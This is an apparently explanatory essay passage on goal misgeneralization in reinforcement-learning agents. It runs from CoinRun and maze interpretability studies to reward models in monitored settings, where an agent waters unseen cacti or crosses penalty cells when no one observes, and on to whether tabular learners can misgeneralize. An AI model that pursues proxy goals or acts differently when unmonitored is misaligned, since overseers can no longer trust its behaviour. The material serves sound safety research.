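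A likely explanation is that the two outputs were trained for different tasks. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin *t* steps away is worth 10 × 0.999ᵗ to an agent that always survives, or about 9.0 at 100 steps and 9.9 at ten. The critic therefore needed a cue for how close the end of the level was, and the wall is an obvious one. The actor only had to choose a direction, and the correct direction was to the right throughout the level.

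We can reproduce the mismatch in the corridor. We pair the actor with b = 2, which goes right 99.8% of the time when the coin is on its left, with a critic that has learned the correct values as a function of distance from cell 9, the right-hand end. We then put the coin at cell 1, open the end wall and add cells 10, 11 and 12. The actor continues to cell 12, but the critic assigns a value of 1 to the cells on either side of cell 9 and only 0.81 to cell 12. Both were exactly right on the states they trained on, but training did not require them to agree on any others.

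Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Checking the critic alone therefore can't establish what the agent will do. If the policy and the values were each stored in a table, neither table would contain anything learned about the far side of the wall.

Garcin and colleagues found a similar difference between the actor and critic across Procgen when they gave each its own network. The actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the critic's contained 35% more. The actor's features for two successive images also contained 23% more information about the action taken between them, while the critic's contained 48% less. The actor and critic shared most of their layers in CoinRun, so these figures can't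 directly explain the CoinRun result, but they show that the two objectives favour different information.

They also prove a limit on how much worse an agent does on new levels than on its training levels. If returns lie between −D/2 and D/2, the average gap is at most

√( 2D² I / |L| )

where |L| is the number of training levels and I measures how much the actor's features reveal about which level it is in. If they reveal nothing, the gap disappears. However, this holds only for new levels of the same kind as the training levels. An actor that always runs right could meet this ideal exactly and still run past every coin that someone had moved.

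Language models can also act against values that researchers can read from their internal activity. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small models navigate a 5 × 5 grid and shop on a simulated website. They trained a linear readout to predict from each model's activity which action was better. On the grid, the readout was right while the model chose a worse action in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, and the reverse happened in less than 2%. This differs from CoinRun, where the critic was wrong too. Unlike a critic, the readout also played no part in training the model, and pushing the model's activity along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on its choices. The models often erred by going back and forth between the same squares, which looks more like a failure of capability than a wrong goal.

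### Corners, colours and keys

The second game was the mouse's maze, in two versions. The first is the one in which the mouse ran to the upper right corner. In the second, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a square region at that corner, and varied the region's size. The corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

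In CoinRun and the first version of the maze, a position competed with an object. The second version of the maze put its objects in random places, so its result can't be explained by networks finding positions easier to learn. In training, the mouse had to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting mazes where the red line was in the way.

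This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things. Both goals earned the same rewards in training, so the network's strong preference for colour over shape must have come from its architecture, its training method or the images themselves.

In the third game, Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses up one for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

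In Keys and Chests, collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly, even in training, because a mouse that collected every key but opened no chests would have earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, reaching the end and reaching the coin were the same event.

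Collecting every key works well with three keys and six chests, because every key will open a chest and chests are easy to find. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Such a goal is hard to write as a reward function. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment, they instead measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying.

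### Inside the maze-solving network

We can't tell by watching the mouse that ran to the corner whether it failed to register the cheese or registered it and went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In that network's training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

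They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them, so this network did not simply ignore it. Networks trained with the cheese in a region only one or two squares across did not pursue cheese far from the corner. A simple statistical model predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from where the routes split to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps.

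The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's behavior even when the number of steps was the same. For an agent that pursued the cheese and planned its route well, only the number of steps would matter. This agent seems more likely to go to the cheese when it looks close.

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high numbers followed the cheese. To test whether the network used these eleven channels, they replaced the channels' contents with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

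The researchers could also redirect the agent without retraining it by raising one of that layer's 32,768 activations, one that corresponded to a chosen place on the map. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.

So the network represented where the cheese was, even though the agent often went to the corner. The wrong goal was therefore probably not just a failure of perception. The agent was also capable of the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization, since it reached the cheese in most mazes.

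The later layers contain signals for directions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines a channel near the output whose high values make the mouse go up, using mazes where this signal was strong at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. When the cheese was in its training region, up was the way to the cheese in 99.5% of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of them, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39%. In the other mazes, up led to the corner. A channel for "right" behaved almost the same way.

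Switching off the "up" channel helped in mazes where going up was rarely useful. With the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found it in 52% of 1,000 mazes, up from 40% with the channel on. When the channel was on, the last layers turned its signal into a move just as they had in training, but in these mazes the signal often led the mouse to the wrong place.

### Can the same route-finding serve any target?

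These results suggest that a network may learn a general skill of finding routes and then apply it to the wrong target, which would explain how an agent can remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal. The experiments support this only in part. Mini and colleagues could not steer the mouse to every location, and their edits worked less well the further the target was from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse better than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network must also have responded to the cheese.

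A clearer separation appears in an agent trained on Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted into Keys and Chests. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that a linear readout from the third layer could identify the agent's next target with 99% accuracy, but its direction of movement with only 64%. In later layers, information about the target faded and the direction became slightly clearer.

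When the researcher removed all the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went for the blue key first in 93% of runs, although nothing blocked its way to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made it go for the green key instead in 94% of runs, and it still navigated well. Such a large change takes the network outside its normal range, but setting the values in chosen areas to zero, which is within that range, also kept the agent out of those areas.

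In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that the network stores target locations and planned routes in different channels. It extends each route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and cuts the route back when it runs into an obstacle, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

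Unlike the maze-solving network, this network has memory and can revise its plan from step to step. Memory may not be essential for planning, though, since *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary feedforward network. Neither study tested whether the planner would work towards a wrong target, but a planner that extends routes backwards from whatever the target channels mark could work towards a wrong one.

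Other agents seem to have no such general skill. *Searching for Goals* studies an agent that plays Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. Linear readouts from the network identified the agent's current goal no better than readouts from the raw game state, and editing the network along those readouts did not change what the agent pursued. Its behavior did change when it received weights from a copy retrained on a new reward, such as killing cows. Transplanting the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most, out of five million, was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has separate sets of reflexes for particular goals, which become stronger or weaker, and reports no sign of long-range planning that could be aimed at any goal.

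The target can also be wrong in more than one way. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft agent that misidentified a villager, and counts this as goal misgeneralization. The mouse's network, by contrast, correctly located the cheese on its internal map and still often sent the mouse to the corner, so a better map of the maze would not have been enough to correct this behavior.

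## When the learned reward model does the generalizing

The maze and CoinRun agents chose actions and estimated returns with networks that shared parameters across states. Some agents also learn a reward model, which predicts the reward for taking an action in a given state. If the reward model is a neural network, the rewards it was trained on also affect its predictions for unfamiliar states and actions, much as the flight-booking assistant's weights determined how it ranked new flights. When those predictions are wrong, the agent can become very good at pursuing rewards that the environment doesn't give.

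### Rewards that the agent never sees

An agent needs a reward model when it can't always observe its rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) gives the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback. Spilling water is just as bad when the owner is out, but nobody is there to tell the robot so. In a monitored Markov decision process, every action earns a true reward, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank. The agent should maximize all the true rewards, including those it doesn't see.

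Treating an unseen reward as 0 can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Parisi and colleagues tried this with a tabular Q-learner on a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping on a penalty cell, and −0.2 for asking to see the reward. The agent learned to walk over the penalty cells without asking, and to ask only on the step into the goal. Nothing generalized here, even though the agent looks as if it is skillfully pursuing a wrong goal. The learning rule itself entered a 0 for each penalty the agent didn't see, so the fault is closer to a badly written reward.

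A table of average rewards works better. Each time the agent observes a reward *r* for action *a* in state *s*, it adds one to a count N(s, a) and then updates the average:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + [ r − R(s, a) ] / N(s, a)

The Q-learner uses R(s, a) as its reward at every step, whether or not it saw the true reward. The state *s* leaves out the state of the monitor, so a penalty the agent once saw still counts when the reward is not being monitored. Parisi and colleagues prove that this agent finds an optimal policy if it can keep visiting every state, if it can observe every reward at least some of the time, and if the monitor never shows a false reward.

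Suppose, however, that the robot never gets any feedback in the right half of a room. One reward function might reward watering plants everywhere, and another might penalize watering them in the right half. Both fit everything the robot will ever observe, but different behaviour is optimal under each. If no single policy is optimal for all the reward functions that fit, the process is unsolvable. A table entry for a reward the agent never observes keeps its starting value, however often the agent visits the state.

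The designer still has to choose that value. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) choose the lowest possible reward. Their algorithm counts how often it has observed each reward, tries to observe those it can, and assigns this minimum to any action whose count is still zero. In their example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent can never see which of the two is on the left, so it assumes the lowest reward there and takes the gold.

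An optimistic default has the opposite effect. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that an agent that assumes high rewards wherever it has seen none will keep returning to places where it can never see any. It can be skilled at reaching these states because it has visited them many times, but the designer's choice of default is what attracts it, as with the optimistic starting values in the corridor.

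### The half-room

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table of rewards with a neural network. Their agent waters eight plants in a room of 10 × 10 squares. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on bare floor. Plants dry out again at random. A table would need more than 10²¹ rows, one for each arrangement of the agent, the plants and their dryness.

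In the half-room test, the agent observes its rewards only while it is in the left half. The reward model trains on those rewards alone. A deep Q-learner trains on steps from the whole room, using the model's predictions as its rewards.

The agent learned to water plants properly in both halves and earned about as much reward in each. This is not surprising, because the network's input is a window of 11 × 11 squares centred on the agent, so a dry plant looks the same in either half except for the position of the walls. The reward model also gets no input indicating whether the monitor is on.

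Two simpler agents, which also used deep Q-learning but had no reward model, did worse. One treated blank rewards as zeros, and it watered plants only in the left half and often spilled water on the floor. The other skipped every step with a blank reward, and it watered some plants in the right half but not those near walls. The shared weights in its value network had carried part of the behaviour over to the right half without a reward model.

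A table of rewards could not have done this. If its entries started at 0, it would predict 0 in the right half both for watering a plant and for watering bare floor. If they started at the lowest reward, −1, it would predict −1 for every action there, even walking, and the agent would stay in the left half. The network did better because it applied what it had learned about plants to the right half, which happened to be correct in this room. The problem is still formally unsolvable, since the same network would have been wrong if watering plants on the right had been harmful.

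### The cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti, all in the unmonitored right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, which the agent therefore never sees. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input clearly distinguished the two. It avoided spilling water on the floor, so it wasn't watering everything.

We can see how this might happen with a simple linear model. The input encodes each square's contents with three numbers: [0, 0, 0] for bare floor, [1, 1, 0] for a plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus. Suppose the predicted reward for watering is a constant plus a weighted sum of the three numbers. The floor fixes the constant at −0.2. A dry plant earns 1, so its two weights have to add up to 1.2. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The prediction for a cactus is then

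−0.2 + 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 = 0.4

The agent waters the cactus because the predicted reward of 0.4 is better than the 0 it gets for standing still, but the true reward is −1. Training on plants affects the prediction for cacti because the two share the middle number. If watering plants had given a reward of −1 during training, the same calculation would predict −0.6 for a cactus, and the agent would leave it alone.

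### A ratio of two billion

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how badly a reward model extrapolates by dividing its average squared error on rewards the agent doesn't see by its average squared error on those it does:

ratio = E[ (R̂ − r)² | unseen ] / E[ (R̂ − r)² | seen ]

R̂ is the predicted reward and *r* is the true reward. In the half-room, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 because both errors were close to zero and about equal. With the cacti, the ratio was 2.05 × 10⁹.

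The second figure is so large mainly because its denominator, the error on seen rewards, is tiny. If the error on unseen rewards is 0.2, an error of 0.0001 on seen rewards gives a ratio of 2,000. If further training reduces the error on seen rewards to 0.0000000001, the ratio rises to 2 billion, although the model's error on cacti is no larger than before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that the ratio kept growing as the model fitted the monitored rewards more closely.

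The reported uncertainty over ten training runs is ± 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times the ratio itself. Ten non-negative numbers can't have a standard deviation of more than about 3.2 times their mean, so the two figures can't be the mean and standard deviation of the same ten ratios. The ratio shows that the model fits the rewards it has seen far better than the rewards for cacti, but its exact value means little. The error on cacti alone, which stayed high throughout training, is more informative.

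### Visited states with unseen rewards

The corridor agent never encountered a coin at cell 1 during training, so it had to apply its skill to states it had never visited. The watering agent spends much of its training among the cacti, so its skill doesn't have to generalize. Its Q-network learns from real steps there how to reach and water a cactus, and only the reward for doing so is extrapolated. If the room had few enough states to list in a table, a tabular Q-learner with the same reward model would learn to water cacti just as well.

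This also changes which remedies could work. More varied experience helped some agents in the T-Maze because they learned from the actual rewards on the other route. Here, more time among the cacti only gives the agent more practice at watering them. The agent needs to see the actual reward for watering a cactus, or have some reason to doubt the reward it predicts.

Watering the cacti could count as pursuing a proxy goal. The goal "water anything plant-like that isn't wet" leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal wherever the agent sees its rewards, and the agent pursues this proxy competently in the right half. The true reward was correct but the feedback was incomplete, which is how Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization. A few observed penalties would probably make the agent stop watering cacti, so it also seems capable of pursuing the intended goal.

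But the watering agent could have the right goal and falsely believe that watering a cactus will earn a reward, like an agent in the T-Maze that is mistaken about which signal it saw. The cacti also aren't new to the watering agent, whereas most accounts of goal misgeneralization involve a change between training and deployment.

The agent's behaviour fits both readings, but an experiment might help separate them. Suppose the agent could track its own uncertainty and give up a little reward to see what reward it was getting. If it checked the first cactus and then stopped watering, "false belief" would be the better description. If it kept watering after seeing the penalty, its behaviour would be harder to describe that way. Mohammedalamen and Bowling included a task with this kind of optional monitoring, but the task had no cacti, and the agent soon learned to stop requesting it.

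The choice between the two readings matters less for the comparison with tabular learning, because in both, rewards for watering plants lead to the wrong prediction about cacti through shared parameters.

### Caution through disagreement

Training many reward models from different random starting weights can give an agent reason for doubt wherever the models disagree. In their botanical garden test, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 such models. The left half of the garden now held both plants and cacti, so the models learned the rewards for both. The right half also held new types of plants, whose codes were absent from the models' training data.

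The method, called k-of-N, repeatedly samples N of the models and trains the policy on the average of the *k* lowest predictions. With 10-of-10 the agent averages all ten sampled predictions, while with 1-of-10 it uses only the lowest.

The table shows how many times per run each agent watered each type of plant, averaged over 30 training runs. For comparison, the second column gives the predictions of the smallest-weight linear model after it has also fitted the reward of −1 for cacti, which makes its weights about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93.

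| Type of plant | Linear prediction | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, [1, 0, 0] | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, [1, 1, 1] | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
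| New, [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear model gives positive predictions for only two of the new types, the two that the agent with one reward model watered most. The networks are not linear, so this match may be partly luck, but the codes alone seem to explain much of the behaviour. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that [1, 0, 0] looked like a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus.

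The cautious agents watered [1, 0, 0] about a fifth as often as the agent with one reward model. Most of that drop already appears in the 10-of-10 column, where the agent averages the models without pessimism. However, the figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The effect of pessimism itself is clearer, since watering of [1, 0, 0] fell by 39% between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, while watering of ordinary plants fell by only about 12%.

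Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't say whether the new plants need water, so we can't tell whether the agents were right to hold back. They also moved some cacti into the monitored half for this test, so it doesn't show whether disagreement among the models would have saved the cacti in the earlier test. The models in that test had never seen a penalty for watering a cactus, so they might all have made the same mistake.

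Judging by the linear model, the answer depends on the starting weights. Suppose each weight starts as a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Training on plants and floor removes only part of this randomness, so predictions for a cactus vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.22σ. The lowest of ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If σ is 0.5, the lowest prediction averages about −0.54, and the 1-of-10 agent leaves the cactus alone. If σ is 0.1, it averages about 0.21, and even the most cautious agent waters the cactus. Both sets of models fit the observed rewards equally well.

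Other approaches to caution also depend on assumptions about what the agent hasn't seen. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove guarantees for a learner that can abstain in unfamiliar situations and receive a reward of 0. They assume a limit on how fast the reward can change as the input changes. For the watering robot, that limit would have to allow the reward to drop from 1 to −1 between two codes that differ in two numbers.

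### A table that drives on predicted rewards

The k-of-N agent in the garden builds on *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021). In one of that paper's tests, an agent saw a handwritten digit and earned a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Asking for help always earned 0.25. When shown pictures of clothing instead, an agent with a single reward network asked for help less than 2% of the time. A 1-of-20 agent, trained separately for each picture, asked 89% of the time. Its networks made different predictions about which digit a boot might be, but they all predicted the same reward for asking.

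The networks had to learn that agreement from training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a little noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, pessimism no longer made the agent more likely to ask for help, because the networks had too little data to learn that asking for help was reliably rewarded.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a table for the policy in their driving test. A car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, and loses 2 for each space of ditch and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In the familiar world, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the new world, they also appear on the road, and no rewards are available anywhere in that world. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards in the familiar world, then used those predictions and the known rules of how the car moves to compute a tabular policy for the new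 world.

Policies that used the average prediction drove at full speed almost all the time, because driving fast on the road had always earned high reward in training and nothing had shown that obstacles there were bad. The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalized the penalty for collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road. Each policy had a separate entry for every state, but the values for states with obstacles on the road came from reward networks that had never trained on such states.

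## Does it strictly require function approximation?

As the driving test shows, an agent that stores its policy in a table can still apply what it learned to new situations. We can find out what is true of tables by writing out the full argument and testing each step.

### The argument and three objections

1. Goal misgeneralization is skilled behaviour, directed at a proxy goal, in situations that are new to the agent.
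2. The behaviour must come from training on the reward.
3. In a table, training doesn't change the entries for unvisited states.
4. Therefore a tabular learner can't show goal misgeneralization in unvisited states.

The cacti are a problem for the first premise, because the watering agent had already encountered them in training. If we count anything the agent got no feedback on as new, the premise holds, but the argument then covers only tables that learn from rewards the agent received.

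The second premise conflicts with definitions based only on behaviour. By the definition of Friedl and colleagues, a tabular agent that breaks ties by moving right in the corridor misgeneralizes its goal, even though training did not produce this behaviour. But an untrained network with random weights might also run to the corner of a maze, and it would be odd to say that its goal had misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues introduce the problem as a failure of generalization, which suggests that the agent must have learned something in one setting and applied it in another. Anyone who prefers a purely behavioural definition can still reject the premise and hold that some tabular agents misgeneralize by luck.

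The third premise is true of ordinary Q-learning, and *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* builds a similar assumption into its theory. An agent there has a near-optimal policy for the histories it has observed and an arbitrary one for the rest. The unobserved histories can add up to

d V_max / (1 − γ)

to the bound on the agent's loss, where *d* is the share of its time that it spends in them (counting early steps more heavily) and V_max is the largest possible return. With γ at 0.9, this term exceeds V_max once *d* is above a tenth. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than V_max, so beyond that point the bound guarantees nothing.

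The argument for a strict requirement is weakest in how it defines a state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two states in a table are unrelated unless they have exactly the same index. But the designer chooses the index, and can assign the same index to a situation that occurs in training and a situation that doesn't.

### A table that walks to the old goal

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal cell in a 20 × 20 grid without walls. A table with one row for each combination of agent and goal positions has 160,000 rows. If the goal stays in one cell throughout training, the agent can update at most 400 of them. If the goal moves after training, even by one cell, the agent uses rows that still hold their initial values.

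Now suppose the designer leaves out the goal's position, which seems reasonable if the goal never moves. The table then has only 400 rows, and training can reach them all. Q-learning converges to the correct values because, with a fixed goal, the agent's position determines everything that happens next. After the goal moves, the agent still uses the same rows, so it takes a shortest route to the old goal. Langosco and colleagues scripted this kind of path as their example of goal misgeneralization. If the old goal was in a corner, the average route is 19 steps, and the agent comes across a randomly placed new goal in fewer than 5% of runs.

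The agent learned this behaviour in training. If the goal had been in the opposite corner, it would have learned to walk there instead. So a Q-learning agent that stores one number for each cell and action, with no neural network, can skilfully pursue a goal that is no longer the right one.

Shah and colleagues would probably classify the result differently, because they count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if quick tuning could make the agent pursue the intended goal. To reach a new goal, this agent would have to unlearn its old route in a large part of the grid, which is likely to take longer than learning from an empty table. That would make the result a capability failure by their definition, though it is goal misgeneralization by the definitions of Langosco and colleagues and of Friedl and colleagues.

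### Is it still a table?

Leaving out the goal's position is a form of state aggregation. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) defines this as a function φ that sorts states into *m* segments. The agent's values and policy then can't distinguish between states in the same segment. In the grid, φ keeps the agent's position and discards the goal's, so *m* is 400 and each segment has 400 states.

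The literature describes such learners in two ways. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) says that aggregation schemes have "tabular-like" properties, and that giving each state its own segment produces an ordinary table. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) treats them as a special case of linear function approximation. These descriptions are compatible, because each segment has one feature per action, equal to 1 for every state in the segment. The gradient kernel between two states in the same segment is therefore 1 for the same action, and a correction made with the goal in one cell applies in full to the other 399 goal positions.

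If "tabular" means a separate entry for every state, the 400-row learner isn't tabular, so it isn't a counterexample to the strict thesis. But when the goal stays in one cell throughout training, the 400-row table and the full table get the same updates to the same 400 rows and end up with the same numbers. They differ only in which row the agent would use if the goal moved.

Aggregation often causes trouble that a designer would notice during training. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that is going from an office to a printer and can end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. The agent's location is a hidden variable, because it affects the right move but is missing from the agent's observation. Any policy that always makes the same move in "hall" takes infinitely many steps on average. The best policy without memory goes east about 60%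 of the time and west about 40%. In the grid, the goal's position is also hidden from the table, but it never varies in training, so hiding it does no harm until deployment.

Theorists measure the harm by how much the optimal values of merged state-action pairs differ. If they differ by at most ε, the merging is called an ε-error aggregation. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) notes that an algorithm can find the optimal policy when ε is zero, but that for any larger ε there are problems in which no algorithm using the aggregation can. In a corridor table that leaves out the coin's position, ε is zero as long as the coin is always at cell 9. If the coin can also be at cell 1, a step right from cell 8 is worth 1 when the coin is at cell 9 and 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, when it is at cell 1, so ε is at least 0.57.

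Some merging happens while the agent learns its policy, although Suau and colleagues consider it normal for merging to happen beforehand. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the G-learning algorithm, which starts by treating the whole environment as one state, then splits the table on any bit of the input that makes a significant difference to the estimated values. If the goal never moves, the bits for its position never change, so the algorithm would not split on them. It could therefore arrive at a position-only table by itself.

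The same merging can also produce the intended behaviour. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces*, the agent sees only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. Its dictionary of recent histories, built from starts within three steps of the goal, can still guide it from much further away. In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020), a tabular Q-learner used a state abstraction learned from earlier tasks to learn efficiently in tasks it had never seen. In both cases, the function that chooses the table row lets different states share an entry.

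*Smaller Abstract State Spaces* also distinguishes errors caused by the agent entering a row it hardly trained from errors caused by a change in the task the rows describe. When the goal moves, the agent makes the first kind of error with the 160,000-row table and the second kind with the 400-row table. With fewer rows, the agent is less likely to enter an untrained one, but more situations depend on each row.

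### A planner with a tabular map

A planner learns a reward function and a map that predicts where each action leads, then searches for the route with the highest predicted return. Suppose a planner in the nine-cell corridor has a tabular map, with one entry for each cell and action, but predicts the reward for entering a cell from two features. "Holds the coin" is 1 or 0, and "is the right-hand end" is 2 or 0.

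In training, the coin is always at cell 9, where the reward is 1. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of 0.2 for the coin and 0.4 for the right-hand end, which produce the correct prediction of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. When the coin moves to cell 1, the planner predicts a reward of 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the right-hand end. If it models the run as ending at the first reward, it heads for the right-hand end from every cell from 2 to 8. Even from cell 2, the discounted prediction for the end is 0.8 × 0.9⁶, or 0.43, which is more than the 0.2 for the coin.

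This planner also meets Shah and colleagues' condition. If we set the second weight to zero, it uses the same map to reach the coin from anywhere in the corridor, so it could already find routes and only its target was wrong.

The target comes from the reward weights, which the planner applies to every cell and every coin position. The planner also uses the same map entries wherever the coin is. If the map had separate entries for each coin position, the entries for a coin at cell 1 would be blank, and the planner would have no route to follow.

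*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for deterministic worlds with a known reward function. Observed steps rule out some possible maps of where each action leads, and each remaining map implies a set of optimal values. Narrowing down the maps first can rule out more candidate values than fitting values directly to the observed steps. But if the map is a table in which any action could lead to any state, learning it first rules out nothing extra. A fully tabular map therefore gives no more information about unvisited states than a Q-table does.

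Their experiment shows that where the sharing happens can change what the agent does. They trained neural networks on every step in 3 × 3 mazes with one wall, and on only the steps along the correct route in certain mazes with two walls. In one cell of a two-wall maze, the correct move was to go right, but going up was better in that cell in all the one-wall mazes. A deep Q-learner carried over the preference for going up and usually chose wrongly. Another agent used the same data to train a network that predicted the effect of each move, then trained its Q-network on steps simulated with that network. It had learned from the one-wall mazes how walls block movement, and it usually chose correctly.

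### A nearest-neighbour memory

Some agents store each experience separately and, in an unfamiliar state, use the most similar one. Suppose a corridor agent has stored "right" as the best action for each of its eight training states. It measures the distance between two states as the difference in the agent's cell plus the difference in the coin's cell.

With the agent at cell 5 and the coin at cell 1, the nearest stored state has the agent at cell 5 and the coin at cell 9, so the agent goes right. The same happens in all 64 unvisited states. Whenever the coin is on its left, the agent walks to cell 9 and stays there, like the agent with two shared weights and b = 2. If training had rewarded it for reaching cell 1, the memory would contain "left" and the agent would walk the other way.

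Each stored action has its own entry, as in a table. The agent shares entries between states when it reads the memory, because the distance measure selects an entry from a different state. The way the memory records actions also matters, because an agent whose memory recorded "towards the coin" instead of "right" would reach the coin from every cell. If the memory returned an action only when the states matched exactly, it would be a lookup table again. Kaelbling and colleagues list local memory-based methods among the function approximators used to represent values.

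### A Bayesian learner with a linked prior

The 400-row table lacks the goal's position, but an agent that observes the whole state can have a similar problem. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) divides the state into a context, which stays fixed during a run, and a part that changes. In the corridor, the context is the coin's cell and the changing part is the agent's cell. If the agent has trained in only some contexts, many environments fit its experience, and it can't observe which one it is in. The fully observed problem therefore becomes partially observed at test time. The paper calls the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process that results from the agent's uncertainty.

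Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can follow a map of the zoo or look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so following the map is best. In a new zoo the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would be better, even though that was never the best policy in training.

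Ghosh and colleagues represent the uncertainty with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability before training. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the prior treats the reward in each state as independent of all the others, evidence from a state *s* reveals nothing about a different state *s′*:

P(reward at s′ | evidence from s) = P(reward at s′)

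A prior that treats the rewards in different states as independent is the Bayesian counterpart of a table. If the prior instead makes those rewards depend on a common cause, evidence about the reward in one state is also evidence about the rewards in others.

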